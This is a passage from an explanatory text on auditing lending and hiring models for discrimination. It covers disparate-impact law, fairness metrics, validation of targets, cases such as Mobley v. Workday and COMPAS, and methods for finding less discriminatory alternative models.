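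But controlling for the wrong factor can hide a gap. Suppose a cruder model than M0 approved two-thirds of applicants in North and one-third in South, whatever else was in their applications. It would approve 600 people from A and 400 from B, as M0 does. Within each postcode the two groups would have the same approval rate, so a regression that controlled for postcode would find no gap. An auditor should therefore report the gap both with and without each control, because the dispute is over whether the lender may rely on postcode.

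A disparity at one stage of a selection process can require justification even if the final totals don't disadvantage the same group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and about 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, and argued that this final result was a defense. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the test had still denied individual Black candidates the chance to compete. An employer therefore can't excuse a biased screening model by correcting the totals at the interview stage. Checking each stage separately can also miss a disparity in the overall result. If a screening model and an interview each select group B at 0.85 times the rate for group A, both satisfy the four-fifths guideline, but the overall ratio is 0.72, below the guideline's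 threshold of 0.8.

Averages can also hide what happens to smaller groups. Suppose half of each group in the lender's example are women, and M0 approves 300 women and 300 men from A, but 150 women and 250 men from B. The approval rate is 45% for women and 55% for men, a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths guideline. A significance test on sex alone would detect the gap, but it would not show that the whole gap comes from B, where 30% of women are approved, half the rate for women or men in A. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal court refused to let Black women combine race and sex in a single claim, although some later courts have allowed it. American appeal courts also disagree about whether workers over 50 can bring a disparate-impact claim when workers over 40 as a whole were not disadvantaged. The EEOC alleged that software used by iTutor, a tutoring company,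 rejected women over 55 and men over 60. Comparing everyone above 40 with everyone below it would obscure both cutoffs.

Testing more subgroups also produces more false alarms. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap in a model that treats every group alike.

### Selection rates and error rates

A gap in selection rates does not show how often the model is wrong about each group. To measure that, the auditor must know who would have repaid, which no real lender fully knows. The example can supply the figures. Suppose 20% of A and 40% of B would default, and M0's decisions divide as follows, consistent with the totals in the earlier example:

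| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 570 | 380 |
| Approved, would default | 30 | 20 |
| Refused, would repay | 230 | 220 |
| Refused, would default | 170 | 380 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The lender can correctly point out that 5% of the people it approves in each group default, so an approval carries the same risk in both. The applicant can reply, also correctly, that M0 refuses 37% of the people in B who would repay but only 29% of those in A. M0 also approves 15% of A's defaulters but only 5% of B's.

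Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this conflict is unavoidable when the groups default at different rates. To approve 15% of B's 400 defaulters, M0 would have to approve 60 of them. For those 60 to remain 5% of approvals, it would have to approve 1,200 people from a group of 1,000. It could instead approve only 5% of A's defaulters, or ten people. For those ten to be 5% of approvals, it could approve only 200 people from A, refusing 76% of those who would repay. The lender can equalise some of these rates, but not all at once unless it predicts defaults perfectly.

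Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if, among people in either group with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% do default. They also considered two other conditions: that people who default have the same average score in both groups, and that people who repay do too. Let *p* be a group's default rate, *x* the average score of its defaulters and *y* the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes the group's average score equal its default rate:

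*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The conditions can all hold approximately only if the default rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

The dispute that prompted much of this work concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups, no imperfect tool could have fully satisfied both sides.

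Discrimination law avoids part of this problem, because most of its tests begin with selection rates or with the treatment of an individual:

| Legal test | What the challenger compares | Does a gap in outcomes require justification? |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate impact | Selection rates, usually with a ratio and a significance test | Yes, if a particular practice caused it |
| EU and UK indirect discrimination | The share of each group that the rule disadvantages | Yes, if the disadvantage is large or persistent enough |
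| Disparate treatment or direct discrimination | How the decision-maker treated one person and a similar person outside the group | No, but it can be evidence |
| US equal protection | The government's purpose, or the terms of the classification | No, but it can be evidence of purpose |
| India and Singapore | The people in the class and the object of the law | No |

Error rates usually become relevant later, when the lender defends its model as accurate. Under the 1978 guidelines, for instance, employers are expected to investigate whether a group's lower test scores reflect lower job performance, which is close to checking calibration. Consumer-protection cases can start with errors. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid because its facial recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as suspected thieves, and alleged that this was especially likely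 for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers.

### Identifying a particular practice

Title VII requires a worker to identify the particular employment practice that causes the gap in outcomes. This was easy in *Griggs*, because the company had written down its diploma and test requirements. It was the main difficulty in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), where about 1.5 million women alleged that the retailer paid and promoted them less than men. Store managers had made most of those decisions using their own judgement. The Supreme Court found no common practice that would let the women sue together, reasoning that leaving decisions to local managers was a policy against having uniform practices. The Court contrasted this with a biased test, which would apply to every applicant.

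A learned model comes much closer to meeting the test. M0 applies one function and one threshold to every applicant, and an auditor can run it again on the same applications, which nobody can do with thousands of managers. This is part of why Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms suit disparate-impact doctrine. The applicant also does not have to identify which input is responsible. Title VII lets a worker challenge a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis, and this condition fits a model made of hundreds of overlapping decision trees fairly well.

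### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American test of these ideas concerns Workday, a company whose software handles job applications for more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. Every employer rejected him, some within hours. The case began with a complaint he made to the EEOC in June 2021 (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*, 2025). The agency dismissed the complaint in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023.

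Workday first argued that it employed none of these applicants. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that the company was an employment agency, but held that it could be an "agent" of employers that had delegated the rejection of applicants to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She did not accept the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case went ahead on disparate impact.

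In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. She found that he had adequately alleged a "unified policy", the use of Workday's AI system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. Workday had objected that employers choose whether to turn the features on and that the effects might differ between employers. Lin answered that a common policy can be tested by its overall effect, even if some employers' results show no gap. However, she said that if the software only sorted applicants by criteria the employer had chosen, Workday would be no more responsible than the maker of a spreadsheet.

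The order also shows that a selection rate can be hard to define. One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, labels applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left open whether any label below "strong" counts as a refusal to recommend an applicant. The answer could change the result, because two groups may receive "strong" labels at very different rates but "low" labels at similar rates. She also held that applicants need not prove they were qualified for the jobs to join the case, although she accepted that unqualified applicants might make the statistics harder to interpret at trial.

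These were rulings on allegations, and the court has not found that Workday's software disadvantages anyone. In March 2026, Lin also held that federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, although HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeal courts elsewhere have held the opposite. In June, she allowed a claim to proceed alleging that the software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports.

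On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the wider case as a class action. On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's arguments. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer configures them. It contends that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

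The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections, whichever employers they applied to. A better test would compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at the two sets of employers, but the plaintiffs have not been able to do that either. Their expert did not analyse age because the data Workday handed over contained no ages. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

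### Estimating groups from names and addresses

Such records are often missing. American lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask applicants their race, and many other companies choose not to record it. In Mobley's case, Lin suggested using graduation year to identify older applicants for the notice. An auditor can use proxies like this to examine a model, even if the model's use of them made it suspect.

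The standard method for estimating race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the census shares of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, then adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and half to group B, and the applicant lives in South, where 20% of A and 80% of B live. The weights are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for A and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for B, so the applicant has a 0.4/(0.1 + 0.4) = 80% chance of belonging to B. The calculation assumes that surname and address are independent within each group.

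These guesses can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose an auditor assigns everyone in North to A and everyone in South to B, which is right for 80% of applicants. The true approval rates are 60% for A and 40% for B, a ratio of 0.67. If approval did not depend on postcode within either group, the auditor would find rates of 56% and 44%, a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths guideline. For the cruder model that decides by postcode alone, the auditor would find 67% and 33%, a ratio of 0.5.

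Surnames would reduce the number of wrong guesses, but the estimated gap could still be too large or too small, depending on how the model's decisions relate to names and addresses, which the auditor may not know in advance. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error. Kallus, Mao and Zhou developed one remedy in 2022, which is to calculate the whole range of gaps that the data allow. If that range includes both a large gap and no gap, the auditor needs better data on some applicants, perhaps from a survey.

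### Obstacles in 15 enforcement actions

Chien and colleagues analysed 15 cases in which regulators or private claimants had challenged an algorithm as discriminatory, and identified missing data on protected groups as one of five obstacles. In 2007 the insurer Allstate settled a claim that its credit scoring overcharged minority customers, but it had no record of its policyholders' race, so the parties could not notify the affected people individually. Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements required the company to reduce differences between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it. The settlement used a version of BISG to estimate race.

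The second obstacle is access to information. Companies may keep poor records or withhold them, and people often do not know that an algorithm assessed them. Mortgage lending is an exception, because federal law requires lenders to report data on their applicants. Borrowers who sued Navy Federal Credit Union could cite research based on those public reports before seeing any of the credit union's internal records.

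Third, investigators struggle to measure a gap in complex systems and to show which practice caused it. Fourth, one company's score often becomes another's input, which makes both tasks harder. Chien and colleagues call this cascading bias. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, which scores rental applicants, partly because its scores drew on credit histories that tend to be worse for Black and Hispanic applicants. They also argued that the scores ignored housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord much of the rent. SafeRent settled for $2.28 million and agreed to change how it scores voucher holders. A landlord who relied on such a score could truthfully say it applied the same rule to everyone, even though the gap came from data two companies away. The remaining obstacle, finding an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, arises only after the company has offered its justification.

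The 15 actions are a small sample, since many complaints never reach a public record. Several of the 15 also ended in settlements. A company can change its software under a settlement without anyone deciding which comparison is right or how large a gap must be before the company has to justify it.

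## Whether the model's aim and accuracy justify the difference

Once an applicant from group B has shown that M0 approves 60% of group A and only 40% of B, the lender has to show that it has a legitimate aim, that the model's target measures that aim, and that the model predicts the target well enough for both groups. A model can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. American employers have had to produce such evidence for their hiring tests since the 1970s, so their cases are a good guide to what a court might want from the lender.

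### How employers validate a test

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), Black workers at a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, challenged two general ability tests that people had to pass to get the mill's skilled jobs. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job related. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a study for its managers to run. Supervisors compared workers within each group of jobs, and the psychologist checked whether the workers they preferred had higher test scores. In some groups they did, but the Supreme Court still found the study inadequate. A learned model can have all the same defects as the study.

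| Defect in the mill's study | The same defect in a learned model |
|---|---|
| Supervisors had no stated standard for good work, so nobody could tell what the tests predicted | Developers train a hiring model on ratings by managers who each meant something different |
| The study covered experienced white workers, but the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white | A lender trains on the people it approved and applies the model to everyone |
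| It covered jobs near the top of the promotion ladder, but the tests controlled entry at the bottom | A developer tests the model on one job and sells it for others |
| Scores matched performance in some groups of jobs but not in others | A good average hides the jobs or people for whom the model predicts badly |

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, issued in 1978 by the federal agencies that enforce employment law, describe what a proper study requires and contain the four-fifths guideline. The Justice Department now considers the guidelines unconstitutional. Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, disputes the department's reasoning in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026).

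The guidelines accept three kinds of evidence, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations under *General standards for validity studies*. A typing test for a typist has content validity because the applicant does a sample of the job. Criterion validity requires data showing that people with higher scores do important parts of the job better. Construct validity requires the employer to show both that the test measures a trait, such as honesty, and that the trait matters for the work. Employers usually have to analyse the job first, which the mill never did, as *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis* points out. They can't rely on a test's reputation or the publisher's sales literature instead of evidence.

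Developers nearly always justify a learned model by its criterion validity. They set aside some of their records, train the model on the rest, and measure how well it predicts the outcomes in the set-aside records. A model that had only memorised its training data would fail this check. But passing it shows only that the model predicts the recorded outcome for people like those in the records.

The guidelines generally count a correlation as evidence if it is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 just passes, although it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance (0.02² = 0.0004). The guidelines warn employers to expect close review when a weak correlation comes from a large sample and the test has a large adverse impact, but they set no minimum correlation. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes replacing fixed significance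 tests with a flexible test of reasonableness, and judging an algorithm by whether it reflects the important functions of a job. Upturn (2018), a research and advocacy group, called for a debate about whether correlation should count as a sign of validity at all.

Some employers lack even a correlation. In 2021, the EEOC obtained a settlement for women whom a trucking company had rejected as drivers because of a test the company could not link to the job. Burrows notes that many of the women had already done the work successfully.

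### Choosing an aim and a target

A perfectly accurate model can still serve a bad aim. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes a predatory lender that uses ordinary predictions of default to find reliable borrowers in underserved communities, where people have few other choices, and then charges them more than their risk warrants. Saving money may also be too weak an aim on its own. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), the European Court of Justice held that an employer could not justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. The aim of the lender behind M0 is easier to justify, since avoiding losses on unpaid loans is an ordinary business need.

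The target is harder to defend. Databases don't record who is a "good employee", so developers choose something that is recorded, such as sales, supervisors' ratings or months in the job. Barocas and Selbst point out that reasonable people will disagree about the choice and that each option can affect protected groups differently. They conclude that designers should estimate those effects before settling on a target, because the disparity may be impossible to avoid later. They add that a court can reject a model because of its target, without examining its accuracy. If a criminal record has no bearing on a job, an employer can't justify screening for one, however well its software does so.

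Courts have sometimes accepted a target that is only loosely connected to the aim. In *Washington v. Davis*, police recruits in the District of Columbia had to pass a test of verbal ability that Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court accepted evidence that test scores predicted results in the police training course. The dissenting justices objected that this evidence did not show the test predicted how well recruits would do police work.

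The recorded target can also carry past discrimination into the model. If managers rated disabled employees below colleagues who worked equally well, the model will learn to predict that disabled people perform worse. Testing it on other records from the same managers won't reveal the problem, because those records contain the same bias. Even accurate ratings can mislead. Barocas and Selbst note that a hostile workplace can make the people it mistreats perform worse, so their records understate what they could do elsewhere.

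### When health costs stood in for health needs

Software used in American hospitals is a well-known example of an accurate model with the wrong target. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year, on the theory that the sickest patients cost the most. It did not use race, and in one hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

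Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic identification for the programme, they had 26% more chronic conditions. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The software therefore selected people who had received care, although the hospital wanted to find those who needed it. Choosing patients by health instead would have raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

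The researchers then trained new models on the same data and changed only the target. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The developer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on an experimental version that combined predictions of health and cost. That version reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, to stop using the software unless the company could show that the software did not discriminate.

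In a 2021 playbook, the researchers told organisations to write down what they ideally want to predict and compare it with what the model actually predicts. A 2024 federal rule required many healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex and similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That duty might not have covered this software, which did not use race.

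An auditor can use the same method on M0 by choosing a measure closer to the lender's aim and comparing people from A and B who have the same score. Suppose the lender records a default whenever a borrower falls 90 days behind. If borrowers from B catch up afterwards more often than borrowers from A, the target overstates the losses on loans to B. M0 could predict the target perfectly and still refuse people from B who would have cost the lender nothing.

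### Counting M0's errors

If the target is sound, the lender can turn to accuracy. M0 is right about 75% of applicants, while approving everyone would be right about 70%. Its refusals are over-inclusive by 450 people, who would have repaid, and under-inclusive by 50, who were approved and defaulted. M0's threshold assumes a $1 gain from each repaid loan and a $9 loss from each default. At those values, M0 earns 950 − 9 × 50 = $500, while approving everyone would lose 9 × 600 − 1,400 = $4,000.

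The figures for each group raise another difficulty:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of M0 | 74% | 76% |
| Accuracy of approving everyone | 80% | 60% |
| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 58% | 37% |
| Share of applicants who would repay whom M0 refuses | 29% | 37% |

M0 is slightly more accurate for B, so the lender could say that it serves B at least as well as A. The last two rows both measure over-inclusion, but a larger share of the refusals in A are mistakes, while a creditworthy person is more likely to be refused in B. Tussman and tenBroek's idea of fit does not determine which of these should count. The last row seems more relevant to a claim of discrimination, because it measures how often people who meet the lender's own standard are refused.

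### Applicants who never get to repay

A real lender could not produce that table, because it never sees whether the 1,000 people it refused would have repaid. M0's accuracy is 97.5% if all of them would have defaulted and 47.5% if all of them would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem, because the decisions being evaluated determine which outcomes anyone can see. Employers have the same problem, since they can't observe the job performance of people they did not hire.

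The gap also affects the next model. If M0 wrongly refuses people from B with short credit histories, the lender will collect few records of them repaying. A new model trained on this data is therefore likely to refuse them too.

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the model would refuse. If the lender approved 100 of the 1,000, about 45 would repay and 55 would default, so it would lose 9 × 55 − 45 = $450, almost everything M0 earns. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so the lender would learn that between 350 and 550 of the 1,000 would repay. Testing only applicants just past the cutoff would cost less, but the lender would learn little about the others.

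Credit bureaus can show whether some refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, although those people were probably safer than applicants whom every lender refused. For human decisions, Lakkaraju and colleagues instead compared strict and lenient decision-makers who had received similar cases. That comparison does not work for M0, which applies the same threshold to everyone. A lender that reports one accuracy figure for all its applicants has therefore made assumptions about the people it refused, and an auditor should ask what those assumptions were.

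### Whether a correlation is enough

Suppose the lender has done all this well, and M0 predicts a sensible target for both groups. Barocas and Selbst argue that American employment law leaves little to dispute in such a case. Developers keep a model because it predicts its target, so requiring it to do so rules out few models. Validation can catch models that predict badly enough, but not models that accurately reproduce an unequal distribution of the qualities an employer wants. For those, the court can only decide whether the target matters enough to the job.

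Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, describes job-relatedness as a tautology if a statistical correlation is enough to satisfy it. She gives the example of a study which found that employees who had installed a new web browser stayed longer in their jobs than those who used the one that came with their computer. Nobody knows why. Suppose M0's lender finds a similar pattern among its applicants:

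| Share who would default | Installed a new browser | Kept the original browser |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16% of 600 people | 26% of 400 people |
| Group B | 34% of 400 people | 44% of 600 people |

Penalising people who kept the original browser would affect 60% of group B and 40% of group A. But the browser is more than a proxy for group membership, because people who kept the original one are ten percentage points more likely to default within each group. On Barocas and Selbst's account of the law, the lender could probably justify using it because it predicts default, which is a legitimate target.

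Kim would go further and require the lender, because it controls the data and the model, to show that errors, unrepresentative records or badly chosen variables did not produce the correlation. If the model is interpretable, people can then argue about whether the browser is an acceptable basis for refusing a loan. Otherwise, Kim would not let the lender rely on the correlation alone. The browser is easy to identify, so the lender would get to make its argument, but Kim does not say how a court should decide it.

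*Incomprehensible Discrimination* (Grimmelmann and Westreich, 2017) argues through a fictional judgment by the supreme court of an imaginary US state whose residents are talking animals. The police department uses a model that predicts officers' performance to a statistically significant degree, and it has hired almost only carnivores since adopting the model. In a sample of four officers, the model scores both carnivores at 150 and both herbivores at 100. The carnivores' actual performance scores are 100 and 200, and the herbivores' are 50 and 150. Each predicted score matches the average performance of the officers who received it, but the model predicts performance no better than species alone would.

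The fictional court requires the department to show that its model is more than a proxy for species, preferably with a causal explanation. For example, an officer's favourite song could be a legitimate input if fast music motivates officers to exercise and fitter officers catch more criminals. The court borrows its standard from 1997 guidance by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, which called for inputs with an "understandable relationship" to creditworthiness.

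The lender could meet part of this test because its browser data, unlike the police model's scores, predict the outcome within each group. It is unclear whether that would be enough. The judgment says a causal explanation is not absolutely required, but also that the court "will not accept an incomprehensible model as a business necessity". On the stricter reading, the lender would have to stop using the browser data.

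Selbst and Barocas object that these proposals treat a plausible explanation as proof that a pattern is legitimate. Browser choice might reflect some unmeasured trait that affects repayment and has nothing to do with race. They accept that intuition catches some mistakes. One medical model learned that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia, which doctors could see was wrong. Patients with asthma had survived more often because they reached hospital earlier and received more intensive care. But if the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk, doctors would not have known how to interpret it.

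People are also good at inventing explanations. Another model distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by whether there was snow in the background. While writing about it, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they checked the original study. They concluded that the explanation would have been equally convincing with either animal in the snow.

They propose that developers document how they built a model, including the aims they weighed, the data they could not afford, and how staff use the scores. The lender could record whether it had looked for a more direct measure of repayment than the applicant's browser. This would help a court judge whether the lender had been careful, but careful developers can still find false patterns. The lender should also have to check whether the browser predicts repayment among later applicants and within each group.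 A coincidence would probably disappear among later applicants, and an input that worked only as a proxy for the group would not predict repayment within each group. Neither check shows whether it is fair to refuse someone a loan because of their browser, and Kim is right that people need to be able to argue about that.

### How much fit each test demands

Courts have occasionally put numbers on fit, and the numbers vary widely between legal tests. In *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on employing anyone who took methadone, a treatment for heroin addiction. The Court accepted that a strong majority of patients did not use illegal drugs after at least a year in treatment, although drug or alcohol abuse among these patients could exceed 25%. That rate was enough for the ban to pass rational-basis review. Of the people M0 refuses, 55% would default,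 so a public lender using M0 would pass easily.

Intermediate scrutiny is much stricter. The Oklahoma law in *Craig v. Boren* (1976) let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, to reduce drunk driving. The state's figures showed that police had arrested about 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving and 0.18% of women that age. Young men were about 11 times as likely to be arrested, but about 98 of every 100 men the law restricted had not been, and the Court struck it down. A stronger correlation might not have saved the law, since the Court later held in *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) that sex stereotypes can be unconstitutional even if statistics support them. Strict scrutiny requires an even closer fit. In its 2023 decision against Harvard's admissions policy, the Court criticised racial categories that grouped all Asian students together as too broad for the university's stated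 aims.

The standard for business necessity depends on the court. Barocas and Selbst cite some courts that require a "manifest relationship" between a test and the job, and one that looks for a significant correlation with important parts of the job. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court went further and held that a cutoff must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. The court upheld the requirement when the case returned in 2002. Between 70% and 90% of people who passed the run could meet the job's physical standards, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed it.

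M0 does not separate people that sharply. Of the people it approves, 95% repay, but 45% of those it refuses would also have repaid. Barocas and Selbst thought that only a minimum-qualifications standard could ensure that courts reject faulty models, and that this standard would almost end the use of data mining in hiring. The second claim may be too strong, since in *Lanning* an employer with good enough data eventually met the standard. But few learned models are likely to separate applicants as clearly as the run in that case did.

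European law also requires a distinction to be proportionate, and accuracy alone does not make it so. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company mounted its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district, because people there had tampered with them. Elsewhere it placed them at about 1.7 metres. The European Court of Justice accepted that preventing fraud and protecting safety were legitimate aims. But it told the Bulgarian court to consider whether other measures would work and, if none would, whether the harm was still excessive. The high meters stigmatised everyone in the district, including residents who had never tampered with one, and made it hard for them to check their own electricity use.

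The lender would face similar questions about the 220 people in B whom M0 refuses although they would have repaid. It might have to show why it could not offer smaller loans or have staff review applicants near the threshold. Even if neither measure worked, a court could still find that the harm to those applicants outweighed the lender's savings.

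## Searching for a less discriminatory model

Suppose the lender persuades a court that M0 serves a legitimate aim and predicts repayment well enough. An applicant from group B can still win by showing that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative, which would have met its needs with a smaller gap. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) note in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that courts rarely reach this third step in lending cases and that regulators usually settle before anyone argues about it.

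A less discriminatory alternative is hard to specify when people make the decisions. A worker who objects to a written promotion exam can propose interviews or job simulations, but nobody knows how the same candidates would have ranked in them. Courts expect evidence that the proposal would narrow the gap between groups. In *Lopez v. City of Lawrence* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled against challengers to written police promotion exams partly because they lacked such evidence.

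When a lender uses a model, anyone who has the lender's data can train an alternative and compare the two on the same 2,000 applicants. Suppose the lender does this and finds M1, which approves 550 people from A and 450 from B. Fifty of them default, the same number as under M0, so the lender still earns $500. The ratio of selection rates rises from 0.67 to 0.82, just above the four-fifths guideline.

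The lender loses no money by switching from M0 to M1, but some applicants lose loans. Suppose M1 refuses 50 people from A whom M0 approved, approves 50 from B whom M0 refused, and three people in each set would default. Then 47 people in A who would have repaid are refused loans, and 47 people in B who would repay get them. A real lender would have to estimate the three defaults in B, because it never lent to those 50 people. Whether a lender may lawfully choose M1 because it narrows a racial gap is a separate dispute.

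### Why many models are equally accurate

M1 is possible because of model multiplicity, the existence of many models with about equal accuracy that decide differently about individuals and groups. A model that judges eight of ten applicants correctly is 80% accurate whichever two it gets wrong, and there are 45 possible pairs. If both mistakes are refusals of creditworthy people from B, the gap between the groups is wider than if the model makes one mistake in each group. With 2,000 applicants there are vastly more combinations, but models can't produce all of them, because a model decides from its inputs and so treats people with identical records alike.

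*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) concludes that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists. The improvement may be small, because there are few mistakes to redistribute when the baseline model makes few, and because nobody knows in advance which changes will narrow the gap most.

Developers produce some of these models by accident. Training usually involves random choices, such as which records to set aside for testing. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing it gives a different model from the same data and method. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models thousands of times with different seeds on public credit, employment and mortgage data. The reduction in the gap varied widely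 between datasets and methods, but after about 60 models, each additional one narrowed it by only hundredths of a percent. Changing the seed is therefore an easy first step, but a lender that wants to narrow the gap much further has to change something else.

### How a search works

A typical search has five steps:

1. The lender chooses a baseline, here M0, and a measure of how well a model serves the business.
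2. It chooses a measure of disparity, such as the ratio of selection rates, and finds or estimates each applicant's group.
3. It trains many candidate models, varying the inputs, the training data, the seed, the settings or the objective.
4. It runs every candidate on the same applicants and plots business performance against disparity.
5. It selects the candidate with the smallest gap among those that perform well enough, and checks the result on people who played no part in the search.

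On the plot, M1 performs as well as M0 and has a smaller gap, so the lender has no business reason to prefer M0. The choice is harder when one model performs better but another has a smaller gap.

The choice of business measure matters because accuracy can be a poor guide to profit. If M0 approved 100 more people, of whom 50 repaid and 50 defaulted, it would be right about the same number of applicants as before, but the lender's earnings would fall from $500 to $100. Besides overall accuracy, lenders use forecasts of dollars lost and two measures of how well a score separates people who repay from people who default. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person who repays as safer than a randomly chosen defaulter. KS is the largest gap, at any cutoff, between the shares of the two groups that fall below it.

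Gillis and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an alternative to match the baseline on two error rates. The false negative rate is the share of people who would repay but are refused, and the false positive rate is the share of people who would default but are approved. M0 refuses 450 of the 1,400 people who would repay (32.1%) and approves 50 of the 600 who would default (8.3%), and M1 has the same two rates.

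A search can also revisit earlier choices, such as what the model predicts. Black, Koepke and colleagues cite work on US tax records in which models that predicted how much money an audit would recover produced a smaller disparity than models that predicted whether a taxpayer had cheated. Changing the prediction needed no new data. Collecting more inputs costs money, but it can pay for itself if the model makes better decisions.

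### Techniques for finding alternatives

Much of what is known about lenders' own searches comes from *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Most of the people who described a search relied mainly on drop-one analysis, which means removing each input in turn and retraining the model without it. A former regulator said that companies tend to go no further. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. Redundant encoding helps explain why, since the remaining inputs can stand in for the one removed.

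**Random search** varies the settings that control training, such as the number and depth of a model's decision trees. Developers do this anyway to find the most accurate model, so measuring the gap for each candidate adds little work. A few of the interviewed firms trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1–2% of the best. At one of them, the lawyers accepted the method because it used group data only to compare finished models. But random search can find only the models that ordinary training produces.

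**A fairness penalty** pushes training towards smaller gaps. Ordinary training minimises a measure of error, *L*(*f*). The penalised version minimises

*L*(*f*) + *λ*|*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>|,

where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two groups' selection rates and *λ* is a number the developer chooses. At *λ* = 0 this is ordinary training, and larger values accept more error in exchange for a narrower gap. Training the model at many values of *λ* gives the lender a range of trade-offs to choose from. The developer can instead impose a constraint, for example that the gap may not exceed five percentage points, and minimise error within it. Selection rates change in jumps as people cross the threshold, which most training methods handle badly, so developers usually substitute a smoother quantity such as the average score. A model can then do well on the substitute and less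 well on the gap a court would measure.

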